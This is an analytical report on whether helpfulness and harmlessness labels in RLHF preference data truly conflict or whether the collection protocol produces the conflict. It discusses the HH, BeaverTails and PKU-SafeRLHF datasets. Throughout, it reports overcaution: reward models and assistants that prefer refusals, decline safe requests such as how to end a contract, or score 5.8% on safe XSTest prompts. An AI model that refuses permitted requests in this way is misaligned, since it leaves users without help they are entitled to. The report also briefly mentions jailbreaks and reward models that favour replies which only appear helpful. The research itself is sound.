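# How the collection of preference data can create conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness labels

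## Preference labels and the three things called a conflict

A language model first learns to predict text, but that training alone produces an unreliable assistant. Developers therefore train it further on human judgements, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's replies and training makes the kind they chose more likely. Most developers want the model to be helpful, meaning roughly that it gives people what they came for, and harmless, meaning that it neither abuses them nor helps anyone do damage. Researchers often collect separate judgements on the two qualities, and the reply judged more helpful is often judged less harmless.

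Researchers disagree about why helpfulness and harmlessness labels conflict. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the two goals often oppose each other, and supported this with measurements on data they had collected at the AI company Anthropic. Others suspect that much of the opposition comes from how the data was collected: which requests people wrote, which replies they had to choose between and what they were told to look for. The argument is hard to follow because "conflict" refers in this literature to at least three different findings, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

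### How a choice becomes a score

Preference data consists of *preference pairs*. Each pair is one prompt with two candidate replies, one of which a rater marks as better on a stated criterion. Someone writes the prompt, and a model produces two replies, which differ because a language model draws each word at random from a range of likely ones. The two replies can also come from different models. The rater then follows an instruction, such as to choose the more helpful reply. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers hold whole conversations this way with a 52-billion-parameter model, choosing between two replies at every turn. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

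A preference label records only which of two replies the rater chose, not why she chose it or whether she thought both were bad.

A *preference model*, or reward model, turns many such bits into a general score. It is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number r for a prompt and a reply. The Bradley-Terry formula links the scores to the choices:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r_B - r_A)}$$

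Suppose reply A scores 1.5 and reply B scores 0.5. Then r_B − r_A is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The model therefore predicts that 73 raters in 100 would choose A. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Here it is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over all pairs.

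The formula uses only the difference between the two replies' scores. Adding ten to both changes nothing, so a model trained only on pairs has no zero point at which a reply starts to be safe. Any rule that puts the replies in the right order also fits the data, so if every winning reply happens to be longer than the losing one, scoring by length works as well as scoring by quality.

Developers then use the score to train the assistant. The assistant writes replies, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the assistant towards replies that score higher. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the preference model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs, using the same formula.

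### Three datasets

Most of the evidence comes from three public collections. The oldest is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data from 2022 (the *HH dataset*), which has roughly 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic built it by *separate collection*, in which the two kinds of label come from different prompts and different tasks, so each pair has only one kind. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, says that workers judged one quality or the other "depending on the task at hand". The dataset is still heavily used. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) counted more than 500 public reward models trained on it in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*.

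*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, uses *joint labelling*, in which the same pair of answers receives a helpfulness label and a harmlessness label. The team had a small model, Alpaca-7B, answer each red-team prompt (one written to provoke a harmful reply) several times, then asked annotators to rank the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The larger release has 361,903 pairs.

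*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a successor from the same university, also puts both labels on the same pair. It contains 166,800 preference comparisons, with prompts mostly written by language models to cover 19 categories of harm. It adds a single overall preference, for which the annotator weighs helpfulness and harmlessness herself. Comparisons alone don't show whether either reply is harmful, so Ji, Hong and colleagues also trained their harm model on a label marking each reply as harmful or harmless.

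### Conflicting pairs

In the narrowest sense of the word, a conflict is a *conflicting pair*, in which raters mark one reply as more helpful and the other as less harmful. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each objective i gives the pair a label p_i, equal to 1 or −1 depending on which reply wins, and the pair conflicts if p_i ≠ p_j for some objectives i and j. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. The conflict rate is the share of conflicting pairs among all pairs that have both labels. It cannot be calculated from the labels of the HH dataset, because none of its pairs has both.

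Li and colleagues found that 53.83% of pairs in BeaverTails conflict, and they took this as a sign that helpfulness and harmlessness are strongly opposed. But two unrelated labels, each set by a coin toss, would disagree on half of all pairs, so 54% looks, on average, more like two nearly unrelated labels than two opposed ones. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) applies this baseline to pairs of reward models that score the same replies. It concludes that the objectives barely conflict on a summarization task, where the two models agreed on close to half of the pairs, but finds that the models disagreed systematically on dialogue. Similar rates have thus been interpreted as strong conflict in one paper and almost none in the other. An average near 50% might also hide sharp opposition on some requests and easy agreement on others.

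If a single preference model is trained on both labels of a conflicting pair with equal weight, the total penalty is smallest when the two replies get the same score, which gives a predicted probability of 0.5. If helpfulness gets 70% of the weight, the penalty is smallest when the model predicts a 0.7 probability that the more helpful reply is preferred. In both cases, the best prediction depends only on the weights chosen in advance, so the model learns nothing about the replies from the pair.

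### Failures of transfer

Researchers also speak of a conflict when a preference model trained on one criterion does badly on data for the other, which this report calls a *transfer failure*. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the reply the rater preferred, and guessing yields 50%. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mixture from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. The models trained on only one kind of data scored significantly below chance on the other kind. A model that had merely failed to learn the other criterion would score near 50%, so these models had learned something that favored the wrong reply on that data.

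Tanwar and Atanasova repeated the exercise on the HH dataset with 54 small reward models and tested them on outside benchmarks. One was AlpacaEval, which tests ordinary instruction-following. On its easy and hard pairs, models trained only on harmlessness picked the right reply 16% to 18% of the time, compared with 87% to 96% for models trained only on helpfulness. On safe requests from the XSTest benchmark that an assistant ought to answer, the harmlessness-only models were right 5.8% of the time.

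The direction can flip, however, on adversarial pairs, where the worse reply looks helpful but does not follow the instruction. On these pairs, the harmlessness-only models scored between 64% and 74%, and the helpfulness-only models between 21% and 41%. Following instructions is surely part of being helpful, so the low scores of the helpfulness-only models can hardly show a clash between helping and avoiding harm. It seems more likely that these models had learned to reward replies that look helpful. All of them were small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and larger models may well learn better rules.

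### Trade-offs in the trained assistant

The third kind of conflict is a *trade-off*, in which training raises an assistant's score on one measure and lowers it on another. Of the three, this is the one users encounter. Bai and colleagues describe early versions of their assistant that recommended therapy to people who expressed any displeasure. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained a series of assistants on PKU-SafeRLHF data with increasing weight on helpfulness. As the weight increased, average helpfulness rose and average harmlessness fell, though they ran each setting only once.

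Conflicting pairs can contribute to a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Li and colleagues drew equal-sized training sets from BeaverTails with 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% conflicting pairs. The more conflicting pairs a set contained, the worse the best available combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness became, and under one training method the 90% set left the model hardly better than before training. But removing conflicting pairs also narrowed the range of balances that the method could reach. Vu and colleagues argue that some conflicting pairs carry useful training signal, so discarding all of them is harmful.

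### Conflict with no conflicting pair

Transfer failures and trade-offs need not come from conflicting pairs, and a toy case shows why.

Suppose a helpfulness dataset is full of pairs like the following. A person asks how to store leftover rice safely. Reply A explains how to cool and refrigerate it, and reply B apologises and declines to help. Reply A is more helpful and also less harmful, because a person without the advice might get food poisoning. Suppose also that a separately collected harmlessness dataset is full of pairs in which somebody baits the assistant with an insult. Reply C is a stream of abuse, and reply D apologises and declines to join in. Reply D is less harmful and also more helpful, because the abuse helps nobody. For every such pair, any sensible rater would choose the same reply as more helpful and as less harmful, so the conflict rate is zero.

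A preference model trained only on the insult pairs can sort all of them correctly with the rule "apologising and declining beats going along", and the Bradley-Terry penalty doesn't push it towards a subtler rule. On the rice pairs, that rule always picks B, so its accuracy is 0%. A model trained only on the rice pairs can learn the reverse rule and pick the abusive response in the insult pairs. Each model scores far below chance on the other set, as it would in a real conflict of values. If a developer uses the insult-trained model as the reward for an assistant, the assistant learns to decline everything, which makes it safer with people who bait it but useless to people who ask about rice.

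A transfer failure may show only that the two datasets have different easy rules. It does not by itself show that any rater would have felt torn over any pair.

Something similar happens in practice with other objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez measured conflict rates before training and checked whether one assistant could improve on two objectives at once. On HelpSteer, where humans had scored the replies, the rates predicted the results well. Helpfulness and correctness disagreed on 2.7% of pairs and improved together at every weighting, while helpfulness and brevity disagreed on 77.4% and, in the main runs, never improved together. On UltraFeedback, where the language model GPT-4 had scored the replies, helpfulness disagreed with honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following on only 16% to 19% of pairs, yet every trained assistant got worse on the second objective. Many of the assistants gave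 long, repetitive replies, some close to a thousand words. When the researchers suppressed the repetition, the scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on average. This also changed the wording and content of the replies, so the cause isn't settled, but much of the apparent conflict seems to have come from how the assistants wrote.

### When a conflict is an artifact of the protocol

A *protocol artifact* is a conflict that disappears when the collection procedure changes while the requests and the raters' values stay the same. To test for one, researchers can have a group of raters label replies to a fixed set of requests, then change one feature of the procedure and have the same people label again. If 50 pairs in 100 conflict the first time and 20 the second, the procedure accounts for the difference. The remaining 20 may be due to another feature of the procedure or to a real conflict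 between the goals. To test a transfer failure or a trade-off in the same way, researchers can train a preference model or an assistant on each set of labels and compare the results.

The reasoning behind the test comes from survey research. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that a genuine preference should stay the same when the question is asked in equivalent ways, and that an answer that changes with the wording or the order of presentation may reflect how the question was asked. One of their examples is the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. An instruction that defines the word can change the labels without changing what raters value. The answer format can also change the labels. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people judged the same replies by rating them and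 by ranking them, and two replies tied in 40.8% of cases with ratings and 30.9% with rankings.

A procedure can pass the test by cheating. Deleting all the conflicting pairs brings the conflict rate to zero, but it changes the set of requests by removing those on which people were torn. Defining the more helpful reply as whichever one is less harmful also brings the rate to zero, but it leaves only one criterion to measure. Holding the raters' values fixed is a deeper difficulty because, as Ghafouri and colleagues also point out, people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If a rater had no settled view to begin with, we can't tell from a change in her labels whether the old procedure distorted it.

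The disputed design choices are whether to collect helpfulness and harmlessness labels on separate prompts, whether the instructions treat "helpful" as doing what the user asked, which replies raters choose between, whether raters judge safety on the reply alone or on the whole exchange, and how much random error to tolerate in the labels.

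## The view that helpfulness and harmlessness really conflict

Bai and colleagues invited crowdworkers to provoke Anthropic's assistant into helping with harmful goals, such as planning a bank robbery. People who think that helpfulness and harmlessness really conflict usually start from a request like this. A reply with a workable plan is more useful to the would-be robber than a reply without one, but the same details that make it useful to him also make it dangerous to others, such as a bank clerk who might be shot. A rater who ranks the replies once by usefulness and once by safety will therefore get opposite orders.

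Bai and colleagues say that harmlessness often acts as a constraint on helpfulness. It rules out certain replies, and helpfulness decides among the rest. On most requests, such as a question about French verbs, the constraint changes nothing because nobody would want to rule out the most helpful answer. In the robbery example, it removes the reply ranked most helpful. They therefore expected the two goals to be only partially anti-correlated. If this is right, the amount of conflict in a dataset should depend heavily on how many dangerous requests it contains.

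Even when a request is dangerous, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels don't conflict for every pair of responses. Suppose the model gives three responses: a robbery plan, a refusal that offers nothing else, and a refusal that suggests ways of dealing with debt. The plan is the most helpful from the user's point of view and the most harmful, so the labels conflict for the plan paired with either refusal. They don't conflict for the two refusals, since the one with debt advice is more helpful and no more harmful.

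In *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) make the same argument about a user who asks how to build a bomb. They say a refusal is harmless but unhelpful, and call this an intrinsic conflict. The argument works only if "helpful" means something close to doing what the user asked. A rater who thinks a bomb recipe helps nobody, including the user, would see no conflict. Defenders can answer that this rater only makes the judgement about harm part of the definition of "helpful", and that a developer must still decide when to refuse a user who plainly wants the recipe.

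Ignorance of a user's intent also creates a trade-off. Tanwar and Atanasova give the example of a request about an email. Their harmlessness-trained model scored a refusal higher, apparently because it treated the request as a privacy violation, while their helpfulness-trained model scored the informative reply higher. An assistant that can't tell the innocent version of such a request from the malicious one must either refuse some people with good reasons or help some people with bad ones. Better judgement reduces both errors, but at any given level of judgement, reducing one increases the other.

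### Mixing the two kinds of data

Bai and colleagues supported this view mostly with measurements of preference models trained on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. They ran the mixture experiment described in the previous section at seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as big as the last. They kept every training set the same size so that no model would do better just because it was trained on more data.

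They took the below-chance scores of the models trained on only one kind of data as evidence that the goals are anti-correlated, but opposite shortcuts, as in the rice and insult example, could produce equally bad scores. The models trained on a mixture did much better. For the larger models, accuracy averaged over the two kinds of test rose steeply when a little of the second kind of data was added, then stayed fairly flat across the more even mixtures, so a small amount of the second kind seems to have produced most of the improvement. The smaller models improved more gradually and had a distinct best mixture, so the proportions matter more for them.

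A second experiment changed the weight of the data instead of its amount. The full dataset had more than twice as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness ones, so they tried multiplying the harmlessness penalty by a factor λ:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

They tried λ values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the model with 13 million parameters and by only 1.5% in the model with 52 billion.

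Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed model may first classify the request and then score the reply accordingly, and that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. This fits the idea of a constraint quite well, because a model that can detect dangerous requests can be strict about them without changing how it treats the others. But it also means that the accuracy loss isn't a good measure of how much the goals conflict. A larger model can get better at detecting a robbery request, but the robbery plan is still just as useful to the robber. The accuracy figures don't measure that remaining conflict, because each pair in this data has only one label to predict.

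Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness data also made models slightly under-confident, so raters agreed with them a little more often than the models' scores implied. Models trained only on helpfulness data predicted very accurately how often raters would prefer a reply.

To test whether any two datasets would conflict like this, Bai and colleagues took comparisons of article summaries from an earlier project, rewrote them as conversations in which a user asks for a summary, and mixed them with the helpfulness and harmlessness data. Large preference models trained on the mixture did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. The team also gave its usual helpfulness and harmlessness training to models already trained on Python code, and the larger ones got better at programming. They concluded that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is relatively unusual.

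The comparison rules out the idea that mixing unlike data is harmful in itself, but it is less clear that it shows a conflict between goals. A request for a summary is easy to recognise, and choosing the better of two summaries doesn't reward or punish refusing. The helpfulness and harmlessness data differ in whether refusing is rewarded or punished, whatever the reason for that difference.

The view that the two goals conflict doesn't imply that a developer must give one up. Bai and colleagues found that assistants trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into harmful replies, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were very helpful and much less harmful. They claim that an assistant must give up some helpfulness on some requests.

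### Inside the reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the conflict inside small reward models that they trained on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. The models' accuracy on the XSTest benchmark shows the effect of mixing the two kinds of data. Each XSTest pair has one reply that answers the request and one that refuses it. The last column is the average of the other two.

| Training data | Requests the model should refuse | Requests the model should answer | Average |
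|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

They emphasise that the mixed models fell short of the specialists, by a wide margin on some tests. On one set of dangerous requests, the mixed models scored 41.6% and the harmlessness-only models 95.8%. The table also supports a more favourable reading. The harmlessness-only models reached 98.7% on the first group by preferring refusals almost everywhere, which is why they did so badly on the second. On average, neither kind of specialist did much better than guessing, and the mixed models were 23 points ahead of both. Losing 13 points of accuracy by giving up blanket refusal doesn't necessarily show that the two goals conflict.

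Next, the researchers identified the neurons (the units of the network) that were most active on each kind of data and switched them off. Without its harmlessness neurons, the harmlessness-only model lost about 12 points on safety tests and gained slightly on helpfulness tests. Without its helpfulness neurons, the helpfulness-only model lost 7 points on helpfulness and gained about 5 on safety. The researchers conclude that each set of neurons promotes one goal and holds back the other.

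Switching off the harmlessness neurons raised accuracy on the XSTest requests that should be answered from 5.8% to 32.8%, and lowered accuracy on those that should be refused from 98.7% to 71.2%. Both figures moved towards 50%, as they would if the damage made the model's choices more random. That could explain at least part of the change without a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Their best evidence concerns the neurons that the two specialists shared. About half of the important neurons overlapped, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random in the same proportions from each layer. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its scores by 10 points on safety tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off the unshared ones lowered them by barely a point.

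They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. An agreement score of +1 means that both transplants changed accuracy in the same direction, and −1 means opposite directions. On safety tests, the average score was −0.5 for the shared neurons and +0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tests, it was close to zero for both. So the two kinds of training seem to change some of the same neurons in different ways, at least in small models and on safety tests. This could be because the goals are opposed or because the two halves of the HH dataset contain different prompts and replies, and looking at the neurons can't show which explanation is right.

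### Reward models that are good at one thing

If the goals conflict, reward models that are unusually good at judging one might be worse at judging the other. Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models, including both dedicated reward models and general chatbots used as judges. They collected replies from 14 language models to thousands of prompts from real users. GPT-4 wrote a list of features for each request and scored the replies against it. When two replies were equally harmless, the one that offered more guidance scored higher, so a reward model that simply favored refusals would not have done well on the harmlessness test.

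In the harder version of the test, a reward model passes an item only if it ranks the best reply above each of several worse ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on helpfulness and twelfth on harmlessness. Starling-RM-34B, a dedicated reward model, came second on harmlessness and eleventh on helpfulness. Among ten strong models, Zhou and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.57 between helpfulness and harmlessness, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. They concluded that it is hard for one reward model to be competitive at both.

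The negative correlation among the ten models is fairly weak evidence. With ten models, a correlation at least that far from zero in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The ten were also selected for overall strength, which tends to create a negative correlation by itself, because a model that judges harmlessness poorly makes the list only if it judges helpfulness very well, and models that are poor at both are left out. Across all 19 models, the correlation is about +0.55, so better judges of one quality were usually better judges of the other.

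Zhou and colleagues point out that some of the chatbots also gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety policies. That lowers a harmlessness score but isn't evidence about whether the goals conflict. They suggest another cause that isn't intrinsic either. Helpfulness labels tend to favour detailed answers and harmlessness labels tend to favour refusals, so a reward model that relies on style will struggle to learn both. The ranking dates from 2024, and newer systems have overtaken the models in it, but the argument about the bomb doesn't depend on the ranking.

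### Training methods that start from the conflict

Recent work on training often starts by assuming that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, describe the two as often anti-correlated. They cite jailbreaks, in which users get a safety-trained model to comply with unsafe requests, as a sign that the conflict remains unresolved. They argue that ordinary training, which adds up the penalties for two goals, can miss a step that would have improved both.

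Suppose the helpfulness label for a pair of replies favours A and the harmlessness label favours B. Let s be the margin by which the assistant favours A over B, and let q = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) be the corresponding probability that A is preferred. With DPO, the slope of the penalty as s rises is q − Y, where Y is 1 if the label favours A and 0 if it favours B. If q is 0.6, the helpfulness slope is −0.4 and the harmlessness slope is +0.6, so raising the margin reduces the helpfulness penalty but increases the harmlessness penalty. Since q always lies between 0 and 1, the first slope is always negative and the second always positive, so no change to the margin on this pair can reduce both penalties.

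Training uses many pairs at once, however, and a large model has many ways to change. A step that helps with the rice question from the previous section may improve the helpfulness total without affecting the robbery question. Chen and colleagues start from the average direction set by the developer's weights and look nearby for one that does better for whichever goal is doing worst. They cap each goal's share of the correction at the weight the developer gave it, so that the correction can't override the developer's priorities. They prove that, under standard assumptions, this process leads towards points where no small step improves every goal. In their experiments with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, it gave better combinations of helpfulness and safety than the methods they compared it with. Some of the apparent conflict during training can therefore be avoided without changing the labels.

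Vu and colleagues also take the conflict as given, and treat it as information. Suppose reply A has a 0.8 probability of being preferred under the helpfulness standard and a 0.3 probability under the harmlessness standard. Any probability the assistant settles on will be at least 0.25 away from one of them. The assistant can therefore keep learning from a conflicting pair, whereas it learns nothing more from a pair on which the standards agree once it agrees with them. Their method spends a limited labelling budget on the pairs likely to change the assistant most, so it picks many conflicting ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they made up between 50% and 60% of its choices. When Vu and colleagues excluded conflicting pairs and spent the same budget on others, average reward fell in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets.

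This is some evidence against treating every conflicting pair as a mistake, but it is weakened because reward models supplied both the labels and the final scores. Reward models don't get tired or misread instructions, so their labels lack most of the mistakes that people make. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether conflicts in human labels are mistakes.

Other researchers want fewer conflicting pairs in the training data. Vu and colleagues describe one 2025 method, by Xu and colleagues, that selects examples on which the goals agree, and another, by Li and colleagues, that constructs new replies on which they agree. The second method can work only if a reply that is both helpful and harmless exists and was missing from the original pair. This is consistent with a real conflict over the robbery plan, but it also suggests that many conflicting pairs are due more to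 the replies the model happened to write than to a conflict between the goals.

The popularity of the premise isn't much evidence for it, since a training method works the same way whether labels disagree because of the raters' values or because of the collection method. Chen and colleagues themselves say that the data behind such goals is often "disjoint or noisy".

### What the view predicts

If the argument from dangerous requests is right, raters who judge the same pairs on both criteria should still give conflicting labels over the robbery plan, because separate prompts did not cause that conflict. Adding better replies to the choices shouldn't remove it either. The debt advice may be much better than a bare refusal, but it doesn't tell anyone how to rob a bank. On ordinary requests, the two labels should seldom conflict.

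The prediction concerns pairs in which one reply complies with a dangerous request and the other doesn't, and the number of such pairs depends on the model that writes the replies. If the model complies with a given request with probability p, and the two replies are independent draws, the chance that exactly one complies is 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for a model that complies half of the time, 18% for one that complies 10% of the time, and about 2% for one that complies 1% of the time. A safer model would thus produce far fewer conflicting pairs even if helpfulness and harmlessness were just as opposed, so a low overall conflict rate would not refute the view.

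A fair test has to keep the plan among the replies that raters compare and look at the pairs that contain it. The argument from dangerous requests would be much weaker if raters mostly stopped choosing the plan as the more helpful reply while still taking "helpful" to mean giving users what they asked for.

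## The view that the collection protocol produces much of the conflict

Many complaints about over-cautious assistants involve requests far less dangerous than the robbery plan. When someone asked a small model trained on the HH dataset how to terminate a contract, it replied that it didn't understand the question. Refusing to explain this protects nobody, so a clash between helpfulness and harmlessness can't account for the reply. Researchers who blame the collection protocol argue that it taught models to treat not answering as safe, and that other researchers then mistook the result for a conflict between the goals themselves.

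Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues reported this example in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, a 2024 audit of the HH dataset whose final version appeared in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They say that Bai and colleagues mentioned the trade-off as a limitation of their dataset, but that later papers came to treat it as inevitable whatever the source of the data.

This history is about half right. Bai and colleagues attributed part of the conflict to their own procedure and advised others to collect harmlessness data differently. But in their introduction they also present the opposition between the two goals as a general fact, without mentioning the procedure. Later authors who treated the trade-off as a law repeated that general claim and left out the explanation based on data collection.

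### The survey of 100 papers

Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 papers that cite Bai and colleagues to find out how the field had interpreted the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They chose the papers by Google Scholar's relevance ranking, which they say is based on citation counts, venue and date, among other things. For each paper, they noted its research area, why it cited the work and whether it used the dataset. They also used the keywords "trade-off", "balance", "tax" and "competing objectives" to check whether the paper mentioned a trade-off, and looked at how it explained it.

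They report that half of the papers present the trade-off as a consequence of safety itself rather than of oversimplified objectives or poor data. Only 16 of the papers they list used the HH dataset, so most authors had little reason to examine its contents.

Chehbouni and colleagues grant that helpfulness and harmlessness can contradict each other. Their example is a request for step-by-step instructions for killing someone, which a helpful model would fulfill and a harmless one would refuse. They object when authors use conflicts like this to excuse a different failure, such as a model refusing to answer a safe question because the question mentions an ethnic or religious group.

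The habit continued after the survey. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) calls the trade-off "well documented" and cites, among other evidence, studies in which safety training made models reject safe prompts. Yet the paper's experiments test whether models accept a request and then refuse a paraphrase with the same intent. Answering the paraphrase is no more dangerous and no less useful than answering the original, so a model that refuses only the paraphrase has simply made a mistake on one of them.

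The figure of one half could be too high or too low. It could be too high because Chehbouni and colleagues count mentions of either a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness or an "alignment tax", which Bai and colleagues use to mean a loss of general ability after alignment training, something they saw in small models. It could be too low because the keywords don't include "tension", the word Bai and colleagues use most often for the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, so the search may have missed relevant papers. Nobody has measured which error is larger.

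Classifying each paper as treating the trade-off as a cost of safety or as a result of bad data also took judgement, and Chehbouni and colleagues report no second reader for this. In another part of the audit, they double-checked a sample of their labels for model replies and found only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Outsiders cannot easily check the count either, because the published list sorts the papers by why they cite Bai and colleagues, not by how they describe the trade-off. About 45 of the roughly 95 papers on the list cite the work for reasons to do with capabilities or optimisation. A share of half seems high, because nearly all of the other papers would have to present the trade-off as the cost of safety, or a fair number of these 45 would.

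The relevance ranking is less of a problem, because much-cited papers are the right ones to read if the question is what the field absorbed. The papers on the list date from 2022 to 2024, though, so they can't show what researchers think now. The survey is evidence about how a belief spread, not about whether it is true, since people can repeat a correct claim without checking it.

### Four causal claims

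Chehbouni and colleagues think the apparent contradiction arises mainly because developers leave ethical considerations to the last stage of training, an explanation that goes beyond data collection. The view that the protocol produces much of the conflict is easier to test when split into claims about particular choices. Four of these claims are in dispute, and each can be true or false independently of the others.

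**Separate collection.** The first claim is that helpfulness and harmlessness labels pull apart because workers attached them to different prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, explain why this could mislead a preference model. Let C be some fact about a rater that influences both the prompts she writes and the replies she prefers. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics and also like detailed, technical answers, so a model can't tell whether detail is good in general or only good for experts. In the HH dataset, the worker's task plays the role of C. To learn how raters with task c would judge a prompt x with replies y and y′, without relying on similar examples, the data must satisfy

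$$0 < P(x, y, y' \mid C = c) < 1$$

for every task c. In words, workers on each task must have some chance of meeting every kind of prompt and reply. A worker whose task is to provoke harmful replies will seldom ask how to store leftover rice, so a model trained on her choices can only guess what harmlessness means there.

If the collection protocol produces much of the conflict, preference models trained on one criterion should stop scoring below chance on the other once raters apply both criteria to the same mixture of ordinary and dangerous prompts. Assistants trained on those labels should also refuse fewer safe requests. If it doesn't, these failures should persist at about the same rate. This view can't explain pairs with conflicting labels, because a separately collected dataset contains none.

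Research on a related kind of training gives this view some support. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that models learn to refuse whenever they meet cues from their harmful training prompts, even in safe requests. The researchers extracted such cues and built 248 safe examples around them. Adding these to safety training produced much less over-refusal than adding about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. How closely the safe prompts matched the harmful ones apparently mattered more than how many there were. But the experiment used example replies, not preference pairs, so it supports the mechanism without testing the claim about labels.

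Separate collection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model ordered pairs of replies the same way only 26.0% of the time on the HH dataset and 26.1% of the time on BeaverTails, which has joint labels. If separate collection caused most of the disagreement, one would expect the models to agree much more often on BeaverTails. The comparison is loose, though, because BeaverTails consists mostly of red-team prompts, which should produce more conflict however the labels are collected.

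Bai and colleagues asked workers on the helpfulness task to choose the "more helpful and honest" reply, and a worker may well take "helpful" to mean "does what I asked". If someone asks for a plan to eat nothing for three weeks, a worker who reads it that way would prefer a fasting schedule to a reply that explains the danger and suggests a safer diet. If the instructions cause the conflict, the same raters should reverse many such choices when told to consider what the user is trying to achieve.

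Li and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation. They found that conflicting pairs harmed training for helpfulness and harmlessness more than training for correctness and verbosity, and they suggest that the definitions of the first two conflict more. This doesn't show whether a better definition would remove the conflict or only hide it. A fair test would need rating instructions that still let raters mark a harmful reply as the more helpful one.

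Raters can only choose among the replies they are shown. Chehbouni and colleagues judged that in over 40% of the harmlessness conversations they read, even the preferred reply was harmful. If all the replies come from one weak model that produces only compliance and bare refusals, every informative reply in the data is also dangerous, and a preference model cannot learn from that data that a reply can be informative without being dangerous.

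A lower conflict rate after adding safe informative replies to the candidate pool would be poor evidence for the claim, because adding any safe replies leaves the robbery plan in a smaller share of the pairs. If a pool of n replies contains one plan, and the labels conflict exactly when the plan is in the pair, the conflict rate is 2/n, which is 100% with two replies and 20% with ten. Better evidence would come from the assistants trained on the labels. If the claim is true, adding safe informative replies to the pool should make the trained assistant more helpful without making it more harmful, because it learns to give useful replies instead of bare refusals. If the claim is false, the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness should be about the same with either pool.

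The fourth claim is that raters mark useful replies as harmful because they judge the reply without the request that prompted it. For example, a reply that states how many tablets of a common painkiller would endanger a small child might look like advice for a poisoner on its own, but it looks like first aid if the rater can see that a parent has just found an open packet on the floor. If the claim is true, showing the same raters the whole exchange should change many of these labels from harmful to harmless, chiefly on ordinary requests; if it is false, the labels should barely change.

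Context can also reveal harm. The reply "Yes, I agree" looks harmless until the rater sees that the user asked whether some ethnic group deserves to suffer. The number of conflicting pairs might therefore rise when raters see more context, even though their judgements have improved. A fair test has to separate replies that look safer in context from those that look worse.

### The strong and moderate forms

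The strong form of this view holds that helpfulness and harmlessness never really conflict, so a good enough protocol would remove every trade-off between them. The moderate form holds that the two conflict on a few requests, and that the protocol makes the conflict look much larger and more general than it is.

*Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) comes close to the strong form. It endorses the idea that harmlessness is a necessary component of helpfulness rather than a constraint on it, and says the two can reinforce each other. But it also proposes that developers put harmlessness first and then maximise helpfulness. A priority order matters only when the two principles favour different replies, so the proposal seems to assume the kind of conflict that the strong form rules out.

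Chehbouni and colleagues hold the moderate form of this view, as their concession about instructions for killing someone shows, although they also write that utility and safety "are not inherently contradictory". The moderate form is close to Bai and colleagues' own description of harmlessness as a constraint on helpfulness. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the measured trade-off comes from requests like the robbery plan and how much from requests that any sensible rater would want answered.

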